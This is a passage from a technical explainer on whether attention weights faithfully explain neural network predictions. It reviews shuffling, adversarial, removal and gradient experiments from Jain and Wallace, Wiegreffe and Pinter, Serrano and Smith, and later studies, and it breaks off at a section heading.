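Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the alternative weights did not come from a working attention layer. In a trained network, the layer computes the weights from the hidden states, and its parameters are trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypass this computation and set the weights directly. They acknowledge that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternatives.

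This objection is a good reason not to treat the alternative weights as an equally valid explanation. It is weaker against the shuffling experiment, which tests whether the output depends on the weights. That test can be informative even when it uses weights the model would never normally produce.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights separately for each example. The search could choose each review's weights independently, whereas a real attention layer has to produce the weights for all reviews with the same parameters. They argue that showing a rival explanation exists would require a whole network that makes the same predictions with different attention weights.

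Finally, they argue that attention provides one possible explanation, not the only one. This is a reasonable point about explanations in general. In the earlier investment example, putting 11,500 dollars into the second investment alone would have produced the same final capital, but that doesn't make the original breakdown wrong.

Jain responds in *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), a joint talk by an author from each side. Jain agrees that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asks whether attention identifies the one the model used. The investment breakdown is correct because it follows from the formula and the amounts invested, but an attention heatmap over words has no comparable guarantee of being correct.

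Researchers still use Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument to justify attention heatmaps. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites it to support showing attention over the sentences of a legal case. The argument answers one objection to such heatmaps, but it is not evidence that they are faithful. The 2025 paper also checks how its predictions change when the most attended sentences are removed, which is more relevant to faithfulness.

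### Equal weights and random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using the same type of BiLSTM on the yes-or-no classification tasks. They first trained networks with all attention weights fixed at equal values. If such a network does as well as one that learns its weights, the task doesn't require attention, and they see no point in using the weights to explain predictions. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1.

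F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, a set of news articles, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey posts. The loss was larger for film reviews (0.902 to 0.879) and largest for diabetes (0.775 to 0.706). Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped AG News and the baseball and hockey posts, which makes sense in a study of whether attention can ever explain predictions. But this doesn't help users of a news classifier, who may still see a heatmap and can't tell that the task hardly needed attention.

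Wiegreffe and Pinter next measured how much attention varies between ordinary networks by training eight that differed only in their random seed, which determines a network's starting values. The attention weights were surprisingly stable on single sentences about films (SST). They varied widely on negative diabetes cases, so it is less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found very different weights there.

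Other studies found more variation. *SEAT* (2022) compared recurrent networks trained with different seeds and found that their attention differed greatly on some SST sentences. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019), Madhyastha and Jain trained networks with ten seeds on many of Jain and Wallace's datasets. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important items differed between seeds.

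Madhyastha and Jain saw similar patterns when they used gradients or LIME instead of attention, so instability between seeds is not specific to attention. The instability also doesn't prove that the explanations are unfaithful, because two networks may rely on different words to reach the same prediction, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. But it means that a heatmap from one network is a poor guide to which words matter for the task in general.

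### A network trained to attend elsewhere

To meet their own demand for a whole network, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversarial networks to copy an ordinary network's predictions while attending differently. For each example, the training objective was

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversarial network, b is the ordinary one, and KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights. A larger λ puts more pressure on the attention to differ. Because the adversarial network has to compute its weights with one set of parameters, it can't use a separate trick for each review.

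The table shows the best F1 among adversarial networks whose average JSD from the ordinary network was above 0.4 or 0.6.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Equal weights | Adversarial, JSD above 0.4 | Adversarial, JSD above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.905 |
| Single sentences about films (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.821 |
| Discharge summaries, type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.895 |
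| Discharge summaries, diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.690 |

On film reviews, an adversarial network reached an F1 of 0.906 with an average JSD of 0.405, and its predictions differed from the ordinary network's by only 0.014 on average. Wiegreffe and Pinter's main text gives the F1 of adversarial networks only up to a JSD of about 0.5, but in their appendix, F1 is still 0.905 at a JSD of 0.615, which strengthens Jain and Wallace's case for this dataset. For anaemia and diabetes, attention that different from the ordinary network's lowered F1 about as much as having no learned attention.

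Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They also show that searching for new weights one example at a time exaggerated how easy it is, since this search found weights that differed more and changed the predictions less than those of their adversarial network. In one film review, the search put all the attention on a single arbitrary word, while the adversarial network still spread it over several. In their plain-language summary, they write that different weights with the same prediction exist but are not necessarily as common as others had claimed.

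In their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe give two interpretations of these results and do not settle on one. In the first, attention is hard to manipulate on datasets where the predictions change quickly as the attention moves, which supports using it as a faithful explanation. In the second, the changes in prediction are small and the variation between seeds is high, so the same results do not support that use.

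The experiment shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee a correct heatmap. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) likewise shows that a model's attention can misrepresent what the model relies on. But the experiment doesn't prove that the ordinary network's heatmap is wrong, because an adversarial BiLSTM could still depend on "terrible" while carrying that information to the hidden state at "the" and attending there.

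### Reusing the weights in a simpler network

In their remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the learned weights pick out informative words. They replaced the BiLSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, and gave it attention weights from various sources. If the weights highlight words that indicate the label by themselves, the simple network should do well.

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
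|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

*F1 score of the simple network.*

On all four datasets, the ordinary BiLSTM's weights were more useful than those the simple network learned. The adversarial weights were much worse on three of them. The exception was Anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive cases in the data and to a few predictive words that are hard for an adversarial network to avoid. The adversarial network's attention also differed less from the ordinary network's on Anaemia than on the other datasets.

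These results are good evidence that learned attention weights are not arbitrary. But a word can be informative without being the reason for the BiLSTM's prediction, so the test does not measure faithfulness directly. The weights may also give the simple network context it is supposed to lack. If the BiLSTM gave "good" a large weight only when there was no "not" before it, the simple network would benefit from "not" without combining the two words.

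Jain and Wallace can fairly conclude that a prediction does not determine the attention weights, even when a single network must produce them for a whole dataset, so a developer who presents a heatmap as the reason for a prediction needs further evidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter can conclude that learned weights usually contain useful information about the words, and that the case against them varies with the dataset. Neither set of experiments shows how often the most attended words are the ones the prediction depends on.

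Jain and Wallace disagreed with Wiegreffe and Pinter partly about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that if an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of others doesn't count against it. For faithful explanations, they consider Jain and Wallace's uniqueness requirement well defined, and they write that the adversarial results should give pause to anyone looking for the one true explanation. By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in LSTMs can be faithful under some conditions and that there is no general answer.

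### Tasks with two texts

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) suggested that attention had done badly partly because most of the experiments used tasks with a single text. They compared these tasks with translation and with tasks that involve two texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task | Score with learned weights | Equal weights in training and testing | Equal weights in testing only | Shuffled weights in testing |
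|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| News articles (AG News) | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Translation of picture captions (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

*Accuracy in %, or BLEU for translation, and the change in points.*

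The results for film reviews also qualify Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test. A network trained with equal weights was almost as accurate as one with learned weights, but an ordinary trained network lost 6.3 points when Vashishth and colleagues gave it equal weights. A network can therefore depend on its attention weights even if the task can be done without them. On AG News the loss was small in both cases, which supports leaving that dataset out.

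In the network used for SNLI, the second sentence influences the prediction only through the attention weights on the first. With equal weights, the classifier receives no information about the second sentence, and accuracy drops to 34%, about what one would get by guessing among three answers. The large losses on SNLI therefore prove that the weights matter to the prediction, but not that the most attended words in the first sentence are the most important ones, since the weights could pass on information about the second sentence in a pattern that doesn't reflect the words' importance.

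Vashishth and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that attention weights cannot reflect the reasoning behind a prediction when the input is a single text. In that case, the attention layer multiplies each hidden state by a number computed from the hidden states themselves, much like a gate in an LSTM. With two texts or in translation, the weights also depend on something else, such as the second sentence, so the comparison with a gate no longer holds.

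The conclusion does not follow, because a gate can show which information a network lets through. The argument would also apply to networks that read a single text and encode each word separately, yet Jain and Wallace found that attention in those networks agreed fairly well with gradients. So what a weight multiplies seems to matter more than whether it is called a gate.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people to judge whether the three most attended words were relevant to the prediction, using 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights for each of two tasks. On film reviews, shuffling reduced the share of examples whose words were judged relevant from 84% to 12%, but reduced the network's accuracy only from 91% to 84%. On questions about short stories (bAbI), shuffling reduced accuracy from 98% to 24%.

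The film-review result gives users reason to be cautious about heatmaps. The heatmap for a correct prediction can make no sense, and even a plausible heatmap may have little to do with the prediction. The human judgments measure plausibility, so they can't show that the original weights on bAbI were faithful.

Plausible highlighting may not need attention. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) compared the attention between two LSTM encoders with human annotations of sentence pairs. It also found that a simple heuristic for choosing words is well suited to producing plausible explanations when one sentence follows from the other.

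### Changing attention as a causal experiment

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) question whether changing attention weights can reveal causes at all. They draw on the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that a causal explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. To find this out, an experimenter must make a "surgical" change, which alters one cause while holding other relevant causes constant. For example, if A affects C both directly and through B, the experimenter must hold B constant to isolate A's direct effect.

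Grimsley and colleagues argue that nobody can change attention weights in isolation, because the weights come at the end of a long series of calculations on the same words. They conclude that attention cannot provide causal explanations of a prediction. They also criticise Jain and Wallace for assuming that strange-looking weights cannot explain a prediction, since such weights might reveal a real causal relationship that people find surprising.

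Jain and Wallace's general conclusion is too strong. They held the hidden states constant when they changed the weights, so their experiments cleanly measure how the weights affect the output, but not the effect of a word, which influences many hidden states as well as the weights. One can measure a word's effect by changing the word and letting the network recalculate everything, as leave-one-out does. Holding the intermediate steps constant is necessary only for isolating a direct effect.

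More recent work on Transformers also suggests that precise changes are possible. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes isolating causes by systematically varying parts of a network. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that removing one attention connection eliminated about 94% of the effect of an edit to a model's internal state, while the model's ordinary behaviour stayed intact. Removing a comparable connection had almost no effect, and restoring the first one brought the edit's effect back. This shows that an attention connection can have a specific causal role, but the researchers found the connection by testing a set of candidates, not by looking for the largest attention weight.

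Grimsley and colleagues recommend that researchers consider non-causal explanations, including mathematical ones. They warn against explanations that seem causal but only give people a feeling of understanding. For instance, someone appealing an automated decision might work to change a highlighted factor that has no effect on the outcome. This warning still applies even if their argument about surgical changes is wrong.

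Changing the attention in a large Transformer is harder to interpret than changing the single set of weights in a BiLSTM. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a model with 40 layers and 40 attention heads per layer produces 160,000 sets of weights for a text of 100 tokens. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed every set of weights at once in several small language models. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which raised the average attention on these tokens by 16% to 24%.

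The change had no measurable effect on the predictions of two models. Its effects on a third were mixed and roughly cancelled out. A fourth seemed to do worse, based on only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through the content of their hidden states, not through the amount of attention they receive. But they confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away, and report the lack of effect at distances of 40 to 90. They also increased attention to a whole class of tokens, so the result provides little evidence about whether the weights on individual words are faithful.

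Rašajski (2026), in *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, turns the idea behind the shuffling test into a training objective for models that analyse facial behaviour. During training, the method replaces the learned attention weights with random ones and calculates the difference between the two outputs:

effect of attention = output with learned weights − output with random weights

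It then trains the model so that this difference predicts the correct label. This should make the output depend on the attention weights and so remove the weakness that Jain and Wallace found by shuffling them. The training does not ensure that the weights rank the inputs correctly. As the SNLI networks show, a prediction can depend heavily on attention weights that are an uncertain guide to which words matter.

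## What happens when the most attended items are removed

The third premise behind "attention is not explanation" is that if attention weights show importance, removing a highly attended item should change the prediction more than removing another item. Shuffling or replacing the weights changes all of them at once, so it can't test the effect of removing a single item.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed items individually and in groups. The most attended item usually mattered more than a randomly chosen one, but removing items in order of gradient-based rankings often changed the network's decision with fewer removals than removing them in order of attention.

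### Removing a single item

Serrano and Smith remove an item r by setting its attention weight to zero and rescaling the others so that they again add up to 1. The weight of every other item k becomes

αₖ / (1 − αᵣ)

The output layer then makes a new prediction from the new context vector. Without the rescaling, the context vector would shrink towards zero in a way the network never encountered in training. The encoder does not run again, so the other hidden states keep any information they have about the removed item. (Leave-one-out, by contrast, usually removes a word before the network reads it.)

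They measure the effect by the JSD between the old and new class probabilities, and by whether the most probable class changes, which they call a decision flip. The two measures can disagree, as in the earlier three-step example, where the output was 0.37 and the decision was "positive".

| Step removed | Its attention weight | New output | Probability of "positive" | Decision flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
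| 1 | 0.7 | 1.00 | 73% | No |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.04 | 49% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 63% | No |

Removing step 1 changes the probability most, from 59% to 73%, but this raises the network's confidence in the same decision. The decision changes only when step 2 is removed.

The main single-item results come from hierarchical attention networks. These use one attention layer to combine the words of each sentence and another to combine the sentences of the text, with a bidirectional GRU before each. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer, so the items they removed were sentences. The networks sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and predicted ratings for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews.

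| Which removal flipped the decision? | Yahoo | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most attended sentence | 8.7 | 12.2 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Only a random other sentence | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Either one | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 89.6 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 87.7 |

*Percentage of test texts.*

The first two rows support attention as an explanation. When only one of the two removals flipped the decision, removing the most attended sentence did so about three to nine times as often as removing the random one. The JSD results also support attention, and in most of the exceptions the two sentences had nearly equal weights.

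Less encouragingly, the last row shows that removing the most attended sentence left the decision unchanged in at least 85% of the texts in every dataset, although the texts averaged only 4 to 16 sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread over a text. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. Even when the most attended sentence had 0.4 more weight than the random one, the difference between the effects of removing them was often close to zero. A large difference in weight therefore does not reliably indicate a large difference in importance.

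### Removing items until the decision flips

Since one removal seldom flips the decision, Serrano and Smith also removed items in order, starting at the top of a ranking, until it did. A good ranking should need few removals. Ideally they would have compared each ranking with the smallest set of items that flips the decision, but a text with 20 sentences has over a million possible sets. They compared attention with three other rankings instead:

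- a random order
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight
- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight

This test covered 24 models. Half were hierarchical, and half had a single attention layer over all the words. Sixteen had an encoder, either a bidirectional GRU or a convolutional encoder that mixes only neighbouring items.

Removing items in order of attention often flipped the decision sooner than removing them in random order. But in 10 of the 16 models with encoders, ranking by gradient required fewer removals than ranking by attention for over half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking required fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight usually reduced the number of removals slightly further.

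The three-step example shows how this can happen. For a yes-or-no classifier, the gradient of the output with respect to an attention weight is the push of that step, θ · hₜ. The pushes are 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0, so removing steps in gradient order starts with step 2 and flips the decision immediately. Removing them in attention order starts with step 1, which makes the network more confident, and flips the decision only after step 2 is removed as well.

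However, the gradient ranking was no better than attention at finding the single most important item. In Serrano and Smith's appendix, the top item by gradient flipped fewer decisions than the most attended item in 14 of the 24 models. This makes sense because removing an item with a large gradient but almost no attention weight has little effect. The top item by gradient times attention flipped more decisions than the most attended item in all 24 models.

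The test also favours gradients in one respect, because it counts only changes away from the predicted class. The gradient is calculated for that class, whereas an attention weight is not tied to any class. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that counting only these changes is a strict definition of importance, and that one could instead count items that push towards any class.

### A lower bar than explaining the words

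Serrano and Smith describe their test as a low bar because it checks only whether attention weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors they multiply. Weights that pass could still mislead a user about which words mattered, because a BiLSTM's hidden states mix information from several words.

In models that applied attention to individual words, decisions flipped after far fewer removals with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one, and after fewer still with no encoder. Serrano and Smith infer that the recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words over many hidden states. Without an encoder, ranking items by attention generally worked at least as well as ranking them by gradients, though ranking by gradient times attention still often flipped the decision with fewer removals.

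With the recurrent encoder, some models' decisions did not change until nearly every item was removed. For a text of several hundred words, even a correct ranking would then be of little use as an explanation, because nobody can consider hundreds of words at once.

But failing the lower bar doesn't prove that a heatmap highlights the wrong words. Suppose a review is negative only because of "terrible", and the encoder copies this information to every hidden state. Attention could be highest at "terrible", but removing the hidden state there would change nothing, because the other states contain the same evidence. Deleting the word itself would flip the decision. Serrano and Smith's results are strong evidence about the importance of hidden states, but establishing the importance of words requires a test on the input.

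### Gradients of attention scores

Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, had already used gradients to check what attention contributes to a decision. They computed the gradients with respect to the attention scores, before the softmax turns the scores into weights. They studied ESIM, a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A BiLSTM encodes both sentences, an attention layer matches each word with words in the other sentence, and a second BiLSTM processes the result.

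For each pair of words i and j with attention score eᵢⱼ, they calculated

|∂S/∂eᵢⱼ|

where S is the network's score for its decision. They paired the sentence "A kid is playing in the garden" with three others, in which a kid was taking a nap, having fun, or having fun with her family. The network correctly judged these as a contradiction, a consequence and neither. Its attention maps for the three pairs looked much alike, but the gradient maps differed. For the contradiction, the gradients were largest where "is playing" met "taking a nap".

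The paper also compares how a small and a large version of ESIM judge whether "A man ordered a book" follows from "John ordered a book from amazon" or from "Mary ordered a book from amazon". Only the large version treated the two names differently. The attention maps of the two versions again looked similar. According to the gradients, however, the large version relied on the match between each name and "man", while the small one relied mainly on "ordered".

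These are a few chosen examples without a removal test, so they don't show how often the gradients are right. But there is a mathematical reason to expect the gradients to be informative. In a classifier with one attention layer and a linear output, the earlier formulas for the gradient of a score and the effect of removing a step differ only in sign and by the factor 1 − αₜ. This factor is close to 1 for most words in a long text, so the gradient is nearly equal in size to the effect of erasing that word's hidden state. The relationship between the formulas is only approximate in ESIM, because a second BiLSTM follows the attention layer.

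### Evidence for or against the prediction

Removal can also show whether an item supports the prediction or counts against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test for this. It takes the item with the largest explanation score, ignoring the sign, and removes it:

ΔC = confidence in the predicted class before removal − confidence after

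ΔC should have the same sign as the item's score, and a mismatch is a violation. Attention weights are never negative, so attention violates the test whenever removing the most attended item makes the network more confident. This happens at step 1 of the three-step example.

Liu and colleagues tested LSTM and convolutional networks on text. They also tested four models, two of them Transformers, on questions about images. They removed items in three ways and averaged the results. The table also gives the average fall in confidence after removing the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of items.

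| Ranking | Violations, other networks | Fall in confidence, other networks | Violations, Transformers | Fall in confidence, Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 0.060 | 46.8% | 0.028 |
| Attention weights | 30.9% | 0.248 | 45.4% | 0.136 |
| Gradient times input | 12.1% | 0.310 | 50.1% | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 0.370 | 41.9% | 0.120 |
| Attention times its gradient | 6.9% | 0.359 | 28.7% | 0.127 |

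Outside Transformers, the most attended item counted against the prediction in almost a third of cases. Yet removing the most attended items lowered confidence about four times as much as removing random ones. Attention can therefore help identify which items matter without reliably indicating whether they support or oppose the prediction. For example, the network classified a Yelp review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage" as negative, but the attention weights could not show that these phrases had opposite effects.

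In the two Transformers, attention did hardly better than random on the violation test. The test counts even a tiny rise in confidence as a violation, so removing an item with almost no effect may or may not count as one. A rate near 50% therefore doesn't mean that the top items strongly oppose the predictions.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of attention's poor performance to its weights having no sign. To test this, they multiplied the weights by only the sign of the gradient or only its size. On Yelp reviews, violations fell from 31% to 16% with the sign alone and 15% with the size alone. On news articles, the size alone did better than the sign alone (7%, compared with 18%), even though size doesn't show whether an item supports or opposes the prediction. Part of the improvement must therefore come from choosing a different top item. Using both worked best, with violations of 2% on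 Yelp reviews and 3% on news articles.

A study of medical images also suggests that much of the advantage of gradients comes from information about the class. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed parts of breast MRI scans in order of importance and measured the average confidence that remained in a Vision Transformer's classifications, so lower scores are better. Random removal scored 0.512, attention from the last layer 0.407, and the two best gradient-based methods 0.336. When they averaged the gradient maps over all classes, so that the maps were no longer specific to the predicted class, the best score was 0.403, about the same as attention's.

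### Weaknesses of removal tests

Like leave-one-out, removal tests can produce inputs unlike the training data, so a fall in confidence may not be due to the missing evidence. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that in such cases removal scores partly reflect the random seed and the network's default predictions, rather than the features it has learned to rely on.

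How an item is removed can therefore determine the result. When Poolpol and colleagues painted image regions black, random removal scored 0.355 and the best method 0.346, a negligible difference. When they blocked the same regions inside the attention layers, the scores were 0.512 and 0.336. One method, HiResCAM, did slightly worse than random removal when regions were painted black, but clearly better when they were blocked.

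Serrano and Smith's procedure disrupts the model less than deleting words does, because every remaining hidden state comes from a real text. But after many removals, the context vector averages a few states that normally have little weight, and the output layer may never have received such a vector.

Retraining the network on incomplete inputs makes them familiar but, as in the IMV-LSTM test, the new network may rely on different evidence. Another remedy is to include randomly masked copies of the examples in the original training, but this doesn't help when testing a network that has already been trained without them. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) discusses such remedies and shows how easily developers can optimise removal-based scores. In principle, a network could detect inputs with gaps and respond in whatever way earns a high score, without its explanations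 of complete inputs becoming more accurate.

Redundant evidence causes a separate problem. If a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", and either word is enough for a negative prediction, removing just one doesn't change the prediction. A test that removes single words would therefore rate both as unimportant, although the prediction depends entirely on the pair. Removing words in groups can reveal their importance, but only if the ranking places both words near the top.

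These weaknesses make the absolute size of an effect hard to interpret. Comparing several rankings on the same network, with the same removal method, is safer because they all face similar problems, though some rankings can produce stranger inputs than others.

### Two removal tests from 2026

The masking test of CVTA, Joshi and Hauskrecht's non-recurrent forecasting network, lacks such a comparison. It followed Serrano and Smith's procedure, but compared only removing the three most attended variables, which raised the error, with removing the three least attended, which barely changed it.

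Almost any attention layer would pass the second half of this test, because removing a variable with a weight near zero barely changes the weighted sum, whatever the variable contains. In the paper's example of a forecast for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, creatinine had a weight of 0.84 and the eighth-ranked variable had a weight of 0.008. The bottom three variables had even smaller weights, so removing them could hardly have changed the forecast.

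Removing the top three in that example would take away 91% of the total weight and multiply the remaining weights by about 11. Such a mixture probably never occurred in training. Across the test data, removing the top three variables raised the squared error for one measure of blood oxygen about 130-fold, from 0.0015 to 0.20. Some of that increase may come from the unusual mixture rather than the loss of important variables.

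The result shows that CVTA's forecasts depend on its most attended variables as a group, but not that attention ranks them correctly or that no other ranking would do better. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, removing items by attention also beat random removal in many models but did worse than removing them by gradient. A stronger test of CVTA would use the same network and separately remove three random variables and the top three by gradient times attention.

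*Reading Why* (2026), a study of Transformers, includes a comparison of this kind and also tries every single-word deletion to find the maximum share of decisions that one deletion could flip. Deleting the word ranked highest by attention times gradient flipped 33% to 40% of decisions, depending on the model, which was 60% to 72% of that maximum. Without the maximum, a low flip rate could mean either that the ranking was poor or that no single deletion could change many of the decisions.

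*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) tested attention in MOSAIC, a detector of fake voices that is also not recurrent. MOSAIC computes six groups of acoustic measurements, such as irregularities in pitch, and each group attends to 13 layers of WavLM, a large pretrained Transformer for speech. The attention map therefore shows which layers each group draws on, not which moments of the recording matter.

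The map barely changed when Won recalculated it on 200 random resamplings of the recordings; the average rank correlation was 0.99. All of these maps came from one trained network, so this doesn't show that retraining with another random seed would produce a similar map.

To test faithfulness, Won removed one WavLM layer at a time from the attention calculation and measured the rise in the error rate. For replayed recordings of real speakers, removing layers with more attention tended to raise the error rate more, with a rank correlation of 0.62. For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28, which is not distinguishable from zero with only 13 layers. Even the positive result is tentative, because its p-value of 0.03 would narrowly miss the usual threshold after a correction for testing two kinds of fake.

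A second experiment suggests why the two cases differ. MOSAIC also passes the average of the WavLM layers to its classifier, bypassing attention. When Won removed the attention branch, the error rate for replayed recordings rose from 2.00% to 2.76%, but the rate for synthetic speech fell from 2.19% to 1.52%. The detector did not need attention to recognise synthetic speech, so there was little reason for the weights to match the importance of the layers.

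## Changing the hidden states so that attention becomes faithful

Several findings against attention may have the same cause. If a recurrent encoder copies the same evidence into most of its hidden states, shuffling the attention weights or removing the most attended state changes the prediction little. In 2020, two groups trained LSTMs to keep their hidden states distinct and then checked whether attention became more faithful.

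### Conicity

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, argue that an LSTM's hidden states point in nearly the same direction. The context vector is a weighted average of these states, so it points that way too, almost regardless of the weights. They measure the similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean state h̄:

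conicity = (1/n) Σₜ cos(hₜ, h̄)

The cosine is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

Suppose a network has two hidden states with attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, output weights θ = (2, −1) and b = 0. The table shows the effect of swapping the two attention weights.

| Hidden states | Conicity | Output before and after the swap | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
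| (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) | 0.999 | 1.07 → 0.83 | 74% → 70% |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.71 | 1.70 → −0.70 | 85% → 33% |

The swap changes the decision only when the states are dissimilar. Even then, conicity is 0.71, because each of the two states makes up half of the mean. For n states of equal length at right angles to each other, conicity is 1/√n, so it should be lower in longer texts. But Mohankumar and colleagues found average conicities of 0.43 to 0.77 in trained LSTMs across 14 datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. On IMDb film reviews, the average was 0.69 for the LSTM and 0.08 for random vectors.

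High conicity suggests but doesn't prove that the attention weights hardly matter, because the measure leaves out the output layer. The weights' effect on the output depends on how much θ · hₜ differs between states. With θ = (20, −20), swapping the weights on the two similar states would change the probability from 83% to 17%. With θ = (1, 1), the two dissimilar states would give the same output under any weights.

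Mohankumar and colleagues also found that the plain LSTM gave punctuation a disproportionate share of the attention. Punctuation marks made up 11.0% of the tokens in Yelp reviews but received 28.6% of the attention. The figures were 10.5% and 34.0% for Amazon reviews, and 11.6% and 23.0% for pairs of questions from Quora. A heatmap that highlights full stops is implausible, but it may still be faithful to the hidden states. Their LSTM reads from left to right, so its state at a full stop can summarise the whole sentence, and the output layer may depend on that summary. A user would then be wrong to treat the weight as a measure of how important the full stop itself is.

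### The orthogonal and diversity LSTMs

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two remedies. The orthogonal LSTM first computes an ordinary hidden state ĥₜ and then subtracts the part that lies along the sum s of all earlier states, which has the same direction as their mean:

hₜ = ĥₜ − (ĥₜ · s / s · s) s

If the first state is (1, 0.9) and the second would have been (0.9, 1), the subtraction leaves about (−0.09, 0.10). The new state is at right angles to the first but has a tenth of its original length, because the two states were so similar. The LSTM's memory cell does not go through this subtraction and can still store information about earlier words.

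The diversity LSTM keeps the standard formulas and adds a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = L + λ × conicity

λ was 0.5 for most datasets. Penalizing conicity is more flexible, since the network can keep some states similar where that helps its predictions. But conicity can be very low even when many states are identical. If half of the states point one way and the other half almost exactly the opposite way, their mean is close to zero. On the Quora questions, conicity fell to 0.04, well below the 0.30 of random vectors, which suggests that some states partly cancelled others.

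| Dataset | Plain LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | Non-mixing encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences about films (SST) | 81.79 / 0.68 | 79.95 / 0.20 | 80.05 / 0.28 | 80.05 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 89.49 / 0.69 | 88.54 / 0.08 | 88.71 / 0.18 | 88.29 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.60 / 0.53 | 95.40 / 0.06 | 96.00 / 0.18 | 92.85 |
| Discharge summaries, diabetes | 92.31 / 0.61 | 91.99 / 0.08 | 87.05 / 0.12 | 85.39 |
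| Question pairs (Quora) | 78.74 / 0.59 | 78.40 / 0.04 | 78.61 / 0.33 | 77.78 |
| Questions that require one fact (bAbI) | 99.10 / 0.56 | 100.00 / 0.07 | 99.90 / 0.22 | 42.00 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 63.07 / 0.45 | 58.19 / 0.06 | 54.30 / 0.07 | 37.40 |

*Accuracy in % / conicity. The last column gives accuracy only.*

The diversity LSTM lost little accuracy except on the news questions, where it lost almost five points. The orthogonal LSTM lost almost nine points on the news questions and five on the diabetes dataset. Mohankumar and colleagues describe the performance as comparable, which is fair for most of the datasets.

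On both film datasets, an encoder that processes each word separately (last column) was about as accurate as the modified LSTMs. Jain and Wallace had found that attention agrees fairly well with gradients in such encoders, so a developer with a similar task could leave out the recurrence. The modified LSTMs are more useful where context matters, as in the bAbI questions.

### Did the heatmaps improve?

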